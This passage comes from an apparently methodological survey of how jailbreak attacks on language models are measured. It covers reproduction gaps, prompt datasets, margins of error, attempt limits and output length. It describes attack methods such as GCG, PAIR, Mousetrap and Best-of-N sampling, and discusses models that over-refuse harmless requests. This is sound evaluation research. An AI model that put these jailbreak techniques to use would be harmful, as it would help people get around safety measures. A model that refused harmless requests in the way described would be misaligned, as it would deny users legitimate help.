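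In a summary for general readers, Fang and colleagues say that the rebuilt attacks usually matched the published rates. That depends on what counts as a match. Thirteen of the 30 were within 2 points of the published rate and 18 were within 5, but six missed by more than 10:

| Attack | Original code available | Published rate | Rebuilt rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | Yes | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
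| SATA-ELP | Yes | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | Yes | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | Yes | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | No | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | Yes | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

The mean is close to zero because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Reproduced rates averaged 2.0 points too high for the 22 attacks with original code and about 4.5 points too low for the eight without it. Factors other than missing code may have contributed to the shortfall. The published rates for those eight averaged 90%, which left little room to overshoot. For three of them, the original researchers had also used human judges, whom Fang and colleagues replaced with GPT-4o.

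The extra round of repair for attacks that fell well short also raised the mean. Six attacks went through it, and Fang and colleagues kept a repaired version only if its rate was at least as high as before. On their figures, the extra round raised the rates of these six attacks by an average of 8.6 points, which adds about 1.7 points to the mean over all 30 attacks. Without that round, the mean difference would have been about −1.5 points.

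High published rates also make the test easier to pass. Half of the 30 published rates were 90% or more, and almost any strong attack would come close to that, even one that differs from the original in important ways. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and checked some attacks in other ways. They compared four rebuilt modules with the original code by hand, scored them between 12 and 16 out of 16, and found no changes to the basic method. One of the four, ReNeLLM, had a rate 13.5 points above the published one, so a module can follow the original method closely and still give a different rate.

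Fang and colleagues found that the main steps of the ISA reproduction matched the original code, yet its success rate was 16 points too low. They suspect differences in message format and default answer length, which are not part of the attack itself. A registry entry that specifies only the attack's steps would miss these differences.

The five attacks that the agents built both with and without the original code raise a further doubt about what counts as a good reconstruction. The individual results were:

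| Attack | Published rate | Built from the paper alone | Built with the code as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

(The last two columns average 66.3% and 87.1%, slightly different from the 66.5% and 86.3% that Fang and colleagues report.) Fang and colleagues treat the increase as a benefit of having the code. The code does make the attacks stronger on average, but the evidence that it makes the reconstructions more accurate is mixed. In four of the five cases, the version built from the paper alone came closer to the published rate. The exception is GTA, where the version built with the code came much closer. Since Fang and colleagues chose some of the five for their large overshoots, the pattern may not hold for the other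 attacks.

When testing the agents, they again confuse a stronger attack with a more accurate reproduction. Removing the planning agent lowered ReNeLLM's success rate from 72.4% to 58.0%, which they count as a loss. But the published rate was 58.9%, so the system came closer to it without the planning agent.

Fang and colleagues matched only one setting per paper, usually the main result on the newest GPT model that the paper tested. A module that reproduces the paper's rate in that setting may fail to do so on another model or with other parameters. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal showed with PAIR that those parameters can matter a lot. Registry maintainers would need to check each module in several settings before users could rely on it across its whole range.

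### Thirty attacks on ten models

After matching each paper's set-up, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The newest model was GPT-5.1, from late 2025, so this is weak evidence about models released since. The results are mainly useful for showing how much a model's apparent safety depends on the attack.

The mean attack success rate against GPT-5.1 was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% for six attacks, including DeepInception, to 94% for JAIL-CON-CIT. Testing with only one attack could therefore make GPT-5.1 look completely safe or almost unprotected, depending on the attack.

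A single attack can also put models in the wrong order. JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded on none of the requests to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which makes that model look far safer than GPT-5.1. Mousetrap, which hides the request behind a series of decoding steps, reverses the order. It scored 82% on GPT-OSS-120B and can't have scored more than about 70% on GPT-5.1. (Fang and colleagues report that the five attacks of Mousetrap's type averaged 50.9% on GPT-5.1. Two of them scored 94% and 90%, which leaves about 70 points for the other three combined.)

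The ranking of attacks can also change between models, so a ranking from one model may not hold for another. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the model's answers had an average success rate of 71.5%, while those that try many random variations averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, the averages were 26.8% and 50.9%. Each group contains only five or six attacks, so these figures don't establish a general rule about either type.

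Fang and colleagues ran the attacks in a common harness but kept each attack's settings from its own paper, so the attacks had unequal resources. PAIR and GTA used far more tokens per request than most of the others. The comparison may also favour newer models, because most of the attacks came from papers that had reported success on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. That selection partly explains GPT-4o's mean of 74.5%.

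Fang and colleagues recommend testing defences against a small but varied set of attacks instead of a single one. The mean still depends on which attacks are in the set and how researchers count them. JAIL-CON's two entries among the 30 scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. Without them, the model's mean would fall from 29.5% to 25.0%.

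## Named datasets and balanced prompt sets

A registry can ensure that two researchers run the same attack, but they may still apply it to different requests. Researchers usually identify their base prompts by the name of a published dataset, such as AdvBench or HarmBench. That works only if every reader who looks up the name finds the same list of requests.

### What a dataset name has to specify

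Suppose the magicians publish TrickBench, a list of 500 questions about tricks, and a tester reports an attack success rate of 60% "on TrickBench". The tester needs to give the version, because the magicians may have corrected some questions since the first release. The tester also needs to give the split, because the magicians may have set aside 100 questions for tuning attacks, and a rate on those isn't comparable with a rate on unseen questions. If the tester used only 50 questions to save money, readers need to know which 50.

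The order of the list also matters, because sorting the file changes which requests are "the first 50." JailbreakBench's saved results give each request's position in the list and a short label, so anyone who uses position to match them to a re-sorted copy will pair results with the wrong requests.

Some attacks need a target response as well as a request. GCG, for example, searches for a string that makes the model begin its answer with the target, usually an opening that agrees to help. AdvBench supplies a target for each request, but StrongREJECT doesn't, so *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024) adds its own. Another team could write different targets and get a different success rate on the same requests.

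### AdvBench

Sources disagree on the size of AdvBench, which has one set of harmful strings and one of harmful requests. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, gives 500 items for each set, but two studies from 2026 count 520 requests. The extra 20 requests could change a success rate by at most about 4 percentage points. Many papers use only 50 of the requests, which can make a much larger difference.

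| Study | AdvBench requests used | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *Compositional Jailbreaking* | 520 | A fixed, varied set reduces the effect of prompt selection |
| *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses* | 520 | An established safety benchmark |
| *Graph of Attacks* | 50 | Cost, duplicates and consistency with earlier papers |
| *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks* | 50 | Consistency with earlier papers |
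| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 | Removes duplicates and near-duplicates |

The two larger studies are *Compositional Jailbreaking* (2026), which combines several ways of altering a request, and *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). The second applies six attacks to each of 520 different requests, which produces 3,120 test prompts. Reading 3,120 as the number of different requests would overestimate the variety of the test.

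AdvBench's repeated requests give researchers a good reason to shorten it. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) reports that 24 of its 500 entries ask how to make a bomb. A model is likely to treat these entries alike, so they act more like one request counted 24 times. Training a model to refuse every request about bombs, with no other changes, could lower the attack success rate by 4.8 percentage points on the full list, but by only 2 points on a 50-item list with one such request.

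Teams that remove duplicates don't all end up with the same list, though. The researchers who counted the bomb requests found duplicates by compressing texts together, since two similar texts compress to little more than the size of one. This method works well when two requests share their wording, but it is likely to miss requests for the same thing in different words. Someone who read the entries by hand would probably keep a different selection.

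The 50-item list is also popular partly because it is convenient. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) set out to compare a new attack with GCG, but GCG's finished prompts weren't available and regenerating them would have taken a lot of compute, so it used the 50 requests from the papers on PAIR and TAP, a related attack that explores a tree of possible prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also took their 50 from the PAIR paper. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks* says only that it used 50 requests, as earlier papers had done. These are probably the same 50, but the matching count doesn't prove it. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that papers report which requests they used and the rule for selecting them.

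A rate on all 520 requests and a rate on the 50 estimate different quantities, because the longer list gives repeated topics more weight. The longer list has less sampling error, but that doesn't make its rate a more precise estimate of the rate on the 50.

Researchers also disagree about the quality of the requests. *Compositional Jailbreaking* describes them as unambiguous, while *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks* calls some of them vague or impossible to answer. Both can be right. For example, a request for a fake news story that would cause panic is clearly harmful in intent, but it doesn't specify the story's subject or how alarming it has to be, so the judge has to decide how much is enough to count as a success.

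### Newer prompt sets

Later datasets tried to correct these faults, but their designers had different purposes.

| Set | Harmful requests | Where they came from | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBB-Behaviors (2024), the prompt set in JailbreakBench | 100, with ten in each of ten categories | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and a competition it absorbed, 55 new | Quick comparison of attacks and defences |
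| HarmBench (2024) | 510 | Partly from the same competition, held in 2023 | Broad comparison of attacks and models, including copyright and images |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | A full set and a small version | Written by hand, with a harm type for each | Realistic, specific questions, so that a judge can tell useful help from empty compliance |
| MLCommons v1.0 (2026) | 264, with 24 in each of eleven categories | Chosen from about 12,000 public prompts in AILuminate, the consortium's safety benchmark | Measuring how much attacks worsen a model's answers |

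Some papers also use only part of these sets. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses* tested 300 HarmBench requests, and *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks* used 60 from the small version of StrongREJECT.

The ten categories in JBB-Behaviors are harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual content, privacy, expert advice, and government decision-making. Chao and colleagues based them on OpenAI's usage policies. They checked that no request appears twice and that a model could fulfil each one in text.

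Because they recorded the source of every request, their results show how much a change of dataset can matter when everything else stays the same. The table gives success rates on Vicuna under one judge:

| Attack | 18 from AdvBench | 27 from HarmBench and the competition | 55 new | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 83% | 81% | 58% | 69% |
| GCG | 83% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Jailbreak Chat template | 100% | 96% | 84% | 90% |
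| Template with random search | 100% | 96% | 82% | 89% |

GCG leads PAIR by 22 points on the new requests, while PAIR leads by a single request on the HarmBench group. A researcher who used only the AdvBench requests would conclude that the two attacks are equally strong.

Chao and colleagues describe the rates as relatively consistent across sources, which is accurate for GCG but overstated for PAIR. They suggest that the new requests often have lower rates because the sources cover different categories. Older datasets have many requests about malware and few about government decisions, so Chao and colleagues had to write more of the latter themselves. Although the set is balanced across categories, the mix of sources varies by category. The table therefore can't show whether the new requests are harder than older ones on the same topic or just cover harder topics.

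### Two meanings of "balanced"

A prompt set can be balanced by including the same number of requests from each harm category or by matching each harmful request with a harmless one. The MLCommons set is balanced across categories but has no harmless requests. JBB-Behaviors is also balanced across categories, and Chao and colleagues wrote a harmless request on the same topic as each of its 100 harmful ones.

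None of these datasets is formally named "balanced challenge set". Chao and colleagues come closest when they describe JBB-Behaviors as covering a "diverse and balanced span of categories", but this refers only to types of harm. Anyone who reports results on a "balanced challenge set" therefore needs to name the dataset and say what is balanced.

Including the same number of prompts in each harm category keeps one type of harm from dominating the average. Matching harmful prompts with similar harmless ones shows whether a model refuses too much.

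### How the mix of categories changes the average

The overall rate on a prompt set is a weighted average of the rates in its categories:

$$r = \sum_{c} w_c\, r_c$$

Here *r<sub>c</sub>* is the rate in category *c*, and *w<sub>c</sub>* is the share of requests in that category. As with the mix of attack types, changing the shares changes the average even if every model behaves as before.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* provides figures for an example. Its developers first sent the plain requests, without any attack, to eight models. The judge labelled 1.56% of the answers about violent crimes as unsafe, which is three answers out of 192. For sexual content, the figure was 20.31%, or 39 out of 192. Under attack, the two rates were almost equal, at 16.67% and 17.67%. Combining the two categories in different proportions gives these averages:

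| Violent crimes / sexual content | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 3.4% | 16.8% | +13.3 |
| 50% / 50% | 10.9% | 17.2% | +6.2 |
| 10% / 90% | 18.4% | 17.6% | −0.9 |

The changes are calculated before rounding. The mix of prompts alone can make the same eight models look more than five times as unsafe on plain requests, but it has little effect under attack.

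The last column is more worrying because it shows what the benchmark is meant to measure. A tester with mostly violent-crime requests would conclude that jailbreaks make models much less safe, while one with mostly sexual-content requests would conclude that they make models slightly safer. MLCommons warns that its judge makes too many errors for the individual rates to be precise, but the overall result would still depend on the mix of requests if the rates were more accurate.

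Using equal numbers from each category prevents such extreme mixes, but the average still depends on how someone chose to define the categories. MLCommons has separate categories for sexual content, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation, which together make up 27% of its requests. JBB-Behaviors puts adult content and child sexual abuse material in a single category, which makes up 10%.

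Expert advice also makes up a tenth of JBB-Behaviors, but MLCommons leaves it out. The MLCommons rules allow full answers to legal, medical, financial and electoral questions as long as the model adds a disclaimer, which someone using a jailbreak would ignore. Two sets can therefore give different averages for the same model even if each has the same number of prompts in every category.

Papers should therefore report the rate in each category beside the overall average. Readers could then reweight the average for their own purposes, for example to match the mix of harmful requests that a particular service receives. They could also see whether a model had improved in general or only in one category. MLCommons publishes category rates for its eight models combined but not for each model, so readers can't yet reweight an individual model's score.

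When a category has ten requests, as in JBB-Behaviors, one request changes its attack success rate by 10 percentage points. Differences between categories may also reflect how difficult the requests are.

### Why harmless requests matter

A chatbot that answered every question with "I can't discuss that" would have an attack success rate of 0%, but it would be useless. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* calls a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" and recommends reading safety scores together with scores for what the system can do.

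Harmless requests can reveal that a model refuses too much, especially if they resemble the harmful ones. A chatbot that refused any message containing the word "coin" would still answer questions about the weather, so revealing the problem would take a harmless question about coins, such as "Who invented the vanishing coin trick?" JBB-Behaviors pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones. For example, it pairs a request for a plan to run a fake charity with a question about businesses that have misused charitable donations.

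When Chao and colleagues sent the 100 harmless requests to two models, Vicuna refused 9% and Llama 2 refused more than 60%. Llama 2's low attack success rates, 0% for PAIR and 3% for GCG, may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. Chao and colleagues ran Llama 2 with a system prompt that stresses safety, which may have made it more reluctant. Even so, the template with random search succeeded on 90% of the harmful requests.

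Harmless requests matched to harmful ones are only a rough check for excessive refusal. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs are borderline and that companies might disagree about whether a model should answer them. They flag a new model or defence only if it refuses more than 90% of the harmless requests, so one that refused 85% would not be flagged. They also say that the check doesn't replace proper tests of usefulness.

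The refusal rate on harmless requests should stay separate from the attack success rate, because a combined score would depend on the proportion of harmless requests in the set.

Sending harmless requests in plain form can also miss one kind of overcaution. MLCommons notes that developers might train a model to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse anything written that way, even benign requests. Such a model would answer all 100 harmless requests in JBB-Behaviors normally, so a tester would have to apply the attack to those requests too to detect this overcaution.

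This test could help explain why, in MLCommons' results, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have misread their answers. If the models also refused harmless requests in the same disguise, it would be more likely that they had recognised the attacks.

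### When "harmful" requests are harmless

A prompt set with a clear name and equal categories can still be a bad test if its supposedly harmful requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues make this objection to a study by Chu and colleagues, which tested 17 attacks on eight models. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Each of the 160 requests was supposed to ask for something the policies forbid.

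Models often answered the requests without any attack, which was the first sign of a problem. The success rate for plain requests ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B to 52% on Vicuna 7B, and it was 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. Either the models were very unsafe or the requests were faulty. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found many that a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the policies. The adult content requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps and one for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

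They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Only one would clearly violate the policy if the model complied. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

Many of the requests ask whether the model can do something instead of telling it to do it. The answer "Yes, I can write campaign messages" gives information about the model's abilities but doesn't include any campaign messages. Other requests leave out essential details. One mentions a campaign without saying that it is political, and Llama 3 responded as if the campaign were for marketing. In another case, Llama 3 only asked for more information. Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

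Chu and colleagues concluded that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. A high success rate on these ten requests is weak evidence that the models will break the ban, because most of the requests don't clearly ask them to.

The size of the problem depends on how the seven borderline requests are judged. OpenAI's policy forbids a model to conduct or "facilitate" political campaigning, so a strict reader could count general advice as a violation, and as many as eight of the ten requests might then be valid. Chouldechova and colleagues published a detailed assessment of this category only, so the share of faulty requests among all 160 is unknown. Their examples still show that the overall rate mixes harmful answers with harmless ones.

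Their analysis gives another reason to record a dataset's version. OpenAI has changed its policy several times since the study, so a request that broke the rules when Chu and colleagues wrote it may be acceptable now. JBB-Behaviors also takes its categories from OpenAI's policies and faces the same risk. A dataset based on a policy should state which version of the policy it uses.

Faulty requests can distort comparisons between models as well as individual rates. Suppose 20 of 100 "harmful" requests are harmless, and two models answer all 20. The first model refuses the other 80, and the second complies with half of them. If the judge counts every answer as a successful attack, the first model scores 20% and the second 60%. The true rates on the harmful requests are 0% and 50%, so the faulty requests make the first model look unsafe and reduce the gap from 50 points to 40. The first model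 could lower its score to zero by refusing the harmless requests too, so the test would reward overcaution.

The error depends on the judge. JailbreakBench instructs its judge to label an answer safe if the request isn't harmful. Under that rule, the 20 faulty requests could never count as successes, so even a model that complied with everything would score at most 80%.

A shared dataset carries these faults into every paper that uses it, so the papers' results can agree because they share the same error. If each team wrote its own requests, their mistakes would at least differ, and a disagreement between two papers might lead someone to look for the cause.

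This problem also affects Chouldechova and colleagues' own test of repeated sampling on Llama 2 7B, which used the same 160 requests. Some of the successes counted in the 83% rate may be answers to harmless questions, so the figure doesn't show that the model will eventually comply with 83% of harmful requests.

They recommend checking, before running any attack, that a compliant answer to each request would meet the definition of harm. A high success rate without an attack is a useful warning that some requests may be harmless, but researchers still need to read them, because an unsafe model would produce the same rate. Maintainers who find faulty requests in a shared dataset should correct them in a new version and keep the old one available. Researchers who saved the result for each request can then recalculate their old rates without the faulty items, provided the remaining requests are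 unchanged.

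## Limits on prompts, attempts and output length

Researchers using the same version of a dataset may still do very different amounts of testing. If a tester of the magicians' chatbot reports a limit of 50 samples, that could mean 50 different tricks, 50 attempts at one trick, or answers that stop after 50 tokens. Testing more base prompts makes the attack success rate more precise. Allowing more attempts per prompt changes what the rate measures and usually raises the rate. Allowing longer answers gives the judge more text to read, which can raise or lower the rate.

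### How many base prompts

Suppose a tester draws *n* base prompts at random from a large population of harmful requests and gets one answer to each. If the attack would succeed on a share *p* of the population, the measured rate varies around *p* from one draw to the next. About 95% of draws give a rate within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*, so the 95% margin of error is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

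With 50 prompts and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.07 percentage points and the 95% margin of error is 13.9 points. A measured rate of 50% is therefore compatible with true rates from about 36% to 64%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

Comparing two rates from separate sets of prompts is less precise still, because both rates contain sampling error. The variances add, so with equal numbers of prompts the margin for the difference is √2 times the margin for a single rate. At rates near 50%, the margins are:

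| Base prompts | Margin for one rate | Margin for the difference between two independent rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points | 19.6 points |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 13.9 points |
| 264 | 6.0 points | 8.5 points |
| 520 | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |

Two success rates near 50%, each measured on its own set of 50 prompts, must differ by about 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A real gap of 20 points would still go undetected about half the time, because the measured gap is about as likely to fall below 20 as above it. The real gap would have to be about 28 points to be detected 80% of the time.

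The margin of error is widest when the true success rate is 50%. At a true rate of 90%, 50 prompts give a margin of about 8 points. The formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%. If none of 50 requests succeeds, it gives a margin of zero, yet an attack that works on 6% of requests would fail on all 50 about one time in twenty.

These margins also assume that the prompts are a random sample, which few prompt sets are. AdvBench's researchers chose what to ask and repeated some topics many times. The formula doesn't account for how much those choices affected the success rate, so the margins are only a minimum for the uncertainty about harmful requests in general.

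### Using the same requests for both systems

Testers can often detect a smaller gap in success rates by running both attacks, or both models, on the same requests and comparing the results request by request. Some requests are hard for every attack, and a shared list ensures that both attacks are tested on the same ones.

Suppose one attack on a chatbot succeeds on 30 of 50 prompts and another succeeds on 22. If each attack was tested on a separate set of prompts, this gap of 16 percentage points is too small to rule out chance. If both were tested on the same 50 prompts, and the weaker attack's 22 successes are all among the stronger attack's 30, then their results differ on eight prompts, and the stronger attack succeeds on all eight. If the attacks were equally good, each of those differences would be equally likely to favor either attack, and all eight would favor the same one less than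 1% of the time.

The same totals can also give much weaker evidence that the attacks differ. If the attacks had only 12 successes in common, one would succeed in 18 cases where the other failed, and fail in 10 where the other succeeded. Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

On JailbreakBench, for example, GCG succeeded on 80 of 100 requests to Vicuna and PAIR on 69. If the two attacks had used separate requests, this 11-point gap would fall just inside the margin of about 12. But Chao and colleagues used the same 100 requests for both. Given these totals, the two attacks' results could differ on anywhere from 11 to 51 requests. The gap would be convincing if they differed on 25 or fewer, but readers need the result for each request to check this.

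### Choosing a smaller set

A tester who can't run a full dataset may use only the first *n* requests. This can bias the success rate, because lists are rarely in random order. In a copy of the MLCommons set sorted by category, the first 50 requests would cover two of the eleven categories completely, include two requests from a third, and miss the rest. Researchers may also debug an attack on the first few requests and so tune it on part of the test set.

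A random sample avoids both problems if the researchers state how they drew it. *AdversariaLLM* describes a toolbox that shuffles each dataset using a chosen random seed, a starting number that lets others draw the same sample. Maple and colleagues took 100 of HarmBench's 400 text requests, keeping the full set's proportions across its seven harm categories.

Running many attacks on a few base prompts doesn't make up for a small *n*. Maple and colleagues tested 36 settings of bijection learning on their 100 requests, which gave 3,600 answers per model. If these were 3,600 independent samples, the margin at a 50% rate would be 1.6 points. But a request that a model refuses under one setting is more likely to fail under the others too, so each further answer adds less information. With *m* results per prompt and a correlation of *ρ* between results on the same prompt, the equivalent number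 of independent samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.2, the 3,600 answers give as much information as 450 independent ones, and the margin of error is 4.6 points. If each request either always succeeded or always failed, the answers would give only as much information as 100 independent ones, the number of requests. Testers who want to generalise to new requests need to test more of them, since extra settings mainly show how the attack varies.

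### How many attempts per prompt

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The probability of at least one success is

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt on a request has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 60% with 90 attempts, the limit Chao and colleagues set for PAIR, and 98% with 392. The probability rises because the tester allows more attempts, not because the attack is better.

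Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not fit attacks that adapt to earlier answers. Maple and colleagues' results for PAIR suggest that it doesn't. On Mistral-7B, PAIR's best template succeeded on 24% of requests with one round and 69% with three. If the later rounds had been no more effective than the first, three rounds could have reached at most 56%. The difference probably comes from PAIR revising its prompts, although with 100 requests some of it could be chance.

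The formula also applies to one request at a time, and requests differ in difficulty. Two models could each have a 20% success rate with one attempt per request. On the first, every request might have a 20% chance of success on each attempt, while on the second, a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Ten attempts per request would raise the first model's rate to 89% (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 0.89) but leave the second's at 20%.

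These two models are the extremes. With independent attempts, any model with a one-attempt rate of 20% has a ten-attempt rate between 20% and 89%, depending on how its vulnerability is spread across the requests. A reader can't convert one rate into the other without knowing that spread.

Real models fall between the extremes, but their success rates can vary greatly from one request to another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, sampled up to 100 answers per request. Some requests succeeded on nearly every sample, others rarely, and many never.

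This unevenness can reverse a ranking of attacks as the attempt limit rises. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using 159 HarmBench requests. One was ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write strings that an attacker adds to a request. The other was text augmentation, which randomly changes letters and capitalization. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt, but text augmentation overtook it by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, text augmentation reached 92.6% and ADV-LLM 75.2%.

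### Generation Exploitation and the value of asking again

Generation Exploitation reached an attack success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, in large part because it sampled 392 answers per request. Huang and colleagues drew eight answers under each of 49 generation settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge labelled only that answer.

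If all requests were equally easy, an attack would need a success rate of only 0.56% per answer to succeed on 89% of them within 392 answers. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the rate per answer was about 20% under most settings. If every request had that same 20% chance, the attack would have succeeded on all of them within 392 answers, so the requests it failed on must have been far harder than average.

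Counting one answer at a time therefore gives Generation Exploitation a success rate of about 20% and GCG 31%, reversing their published order. Generation Exploitation's 58-point lead could come entirely from the number of attempts. The two rates come from separate experiments, though, so they don't prove that GCG is stronger.

Comparing an attack with repeated plain requests helps show how much the attack adds. Chouldechova and colleagues reached a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B by sampling 50 answers to each of 160 plain requests. The requests came from Chu and colleagues' study of 17 attacks, so the 83% can be compared with that study's results.

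Chu and colleagues had also given each attack about 50 attempts per request. Their strongest attack on this model succeeded 88% of the time (± 4 points), and most of the others were below 60%. On these figures, repeating the plain request did better than most of the attacks. The 5-point gap between repeating the plain request and the strongest attack means little, because the two teams used different judges. Some of the 160 requests were also harmless, which raises the success rates of both plain requests and attacks.

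Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that anyone who scores an attack by the best of *K* answers should show that it beats the best of *K* answers to the plain request. They suggest Best-of-N, which alters the request slightly before each attempt, as a harder baseline. Without one of these baselines, a reader can't tell whether an attack succeeded because of its method or because it had many tries.

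### What counts as an attempt

An attempt limit makes a comparison fair only if each attack uses about the same amount of computation per attempt. Nguyen and colleagues' rerun of DeepInception and rewriting showed that allowing each attack the same number of answers doesn't guarantee this. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG against 7-billion-parameter models, it needed 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to produce a single attack prompt. Best-of-N uses almost no computing time to prepare each prompt and nearly all of it to generate answers. A limit of one answer therefore favours GCG, while a limit on total computing time may favour Best-of-N.

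The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox measures an attack's effort by the number of times it runs the model, the time it takes, and the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It also separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of generating answers to it. This matters when an attacker can reuse a prompt, because the attacker only has to find it once.

The toolbox also tests GCG's current string at every step of the search. This shows how quickly the attack improves, but it gives GCG many more chances to succeed. In the experiment on faults in attack code, *AdversariaLLM* counted a request as broken if any string tested so far had succeeded. Those rates are not comparable with a rate for GCG's final string alone.

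Mazeika and colleagues avoid some of these problems by defining the attack success rate as the share of attack prompts that succeed, instead of counting whether at least one did. If an attack produces ten prompts for the same request and three succeed, the success rate for that request is 30%. Under this rule, an attacker can't raise the expected rate just by submitting more prompts of the same quality. But the rule doesn't limit how much searching an attack does before it submits a prompt, and the resulting rate is of little use for assessing an attacker who needs only one success.

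Mazeika and colleagues also have the target model choose its most likely next token every time, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. However, Chouldechova and colleagues used an equivalent setting and sometimes got slightly different answers to the same request, possibly because they had split the model across several processors and used low-precision arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues object to relying only on this setting because many people use models with some randomness, and a test without it misses harmful answers that appear only occasionally.

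### Output length

When Mazeika and colleagues measured success by phrase matching, longer answers lowered the success rate by up to 30%. They set the output limit at 512 tokens for every model, which was long enough for the success rates from their own classifier to stabilize.

Suppose the magicians' chatbot begins, "The vanishing coin is a classic of close-up magic," and doesn't say "I can't explain how it works" until its third sentence. With a limit of 15 tokens, a phrase-matching judge detects no refusal and records a success. With a limit of 100, it detects the refusal and records a failure, even though the chatbot behaved the same way.

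Chouldechova and colleagues argue that when a judge changes its label from success to failure because an answer became longer, the fault lies more with the judge than with the length limit. If an answer already contains harmful instructions, adding text is unlikely to make it harmless unless the model retracts them.

A short output limit can also hide real successes. Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on answers in which a model refuses and then does what the user asked anyway. If the limit cuts off such an answer after the refusal, the judge never receives the harmful part. A judge that requires specific, usable help may also reject an answer that stops halfway through the instructions. So a short limit can inflate the success rate under one judge and lower it under another.

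A universal limit of 512 tokens has drawbacks too. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same limit allows more text from some models than from others. A model that writes out its reasoning first may run out of tokens before it starts to answer. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in material that a model reads from other software, instead allowed 1,536 tokens for three model families and 4,096 for a fourth, and these limits rarely cut off an answer. Because the settings differed, the study compared conditions within each family and didn't rank the families.

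For most purposes, an output limit that almost never cuts off an answer is better than a short limit applied equally to every model. An attacker who receives half an answer can usually ask the model to continue, so cutting answers short rarely prevents an attack. Researchers should still publish the limit and the share of answers that reached it, since a high share for one model would make its success rate hard to compare with those of other models.

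### Attackers without a limit

Real attackers can make more attempts than a benchmark allows. Feng and colleagues argue that a success rate based on one attempt underestimates the danger because attackers can automate thousands of attempts. On this view, the rate at a large attempt limit measures risk more accurately.

A low one-attempt rate is poor evidence of safety, because a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand tries will give one fairly soon to someone who automates the requests. But attempts cost money, and a provider may block an account that sends the same harmful request hundreds of times. The attacker also has to find the one useful answer among hundreds. Software can help with this. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiments, picking an answer with Huang and colleagues' scoring model gave only slightly lower success rates than picking it with the judge itself.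 However, that scoring model was trained on the same kind of data as the judge, so an attacker's own software may do worse.

An unlimited test would also be a poor way to compare systems, because many rates would be close to 100%. Feng and colleagues measured 12 combinations of attack, model and judge at 1,000 attempts, and ten of the rates were about 88% or higher. The judge's false positives also accumulate over that many attempts. Fixing the attempt limit is useful even if attackers ignore it, because it ensures that two rates cover the same number of attempts. But a developer still won't know which limit matches the attackers that the model will face.

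### Reporting a curve over attempts

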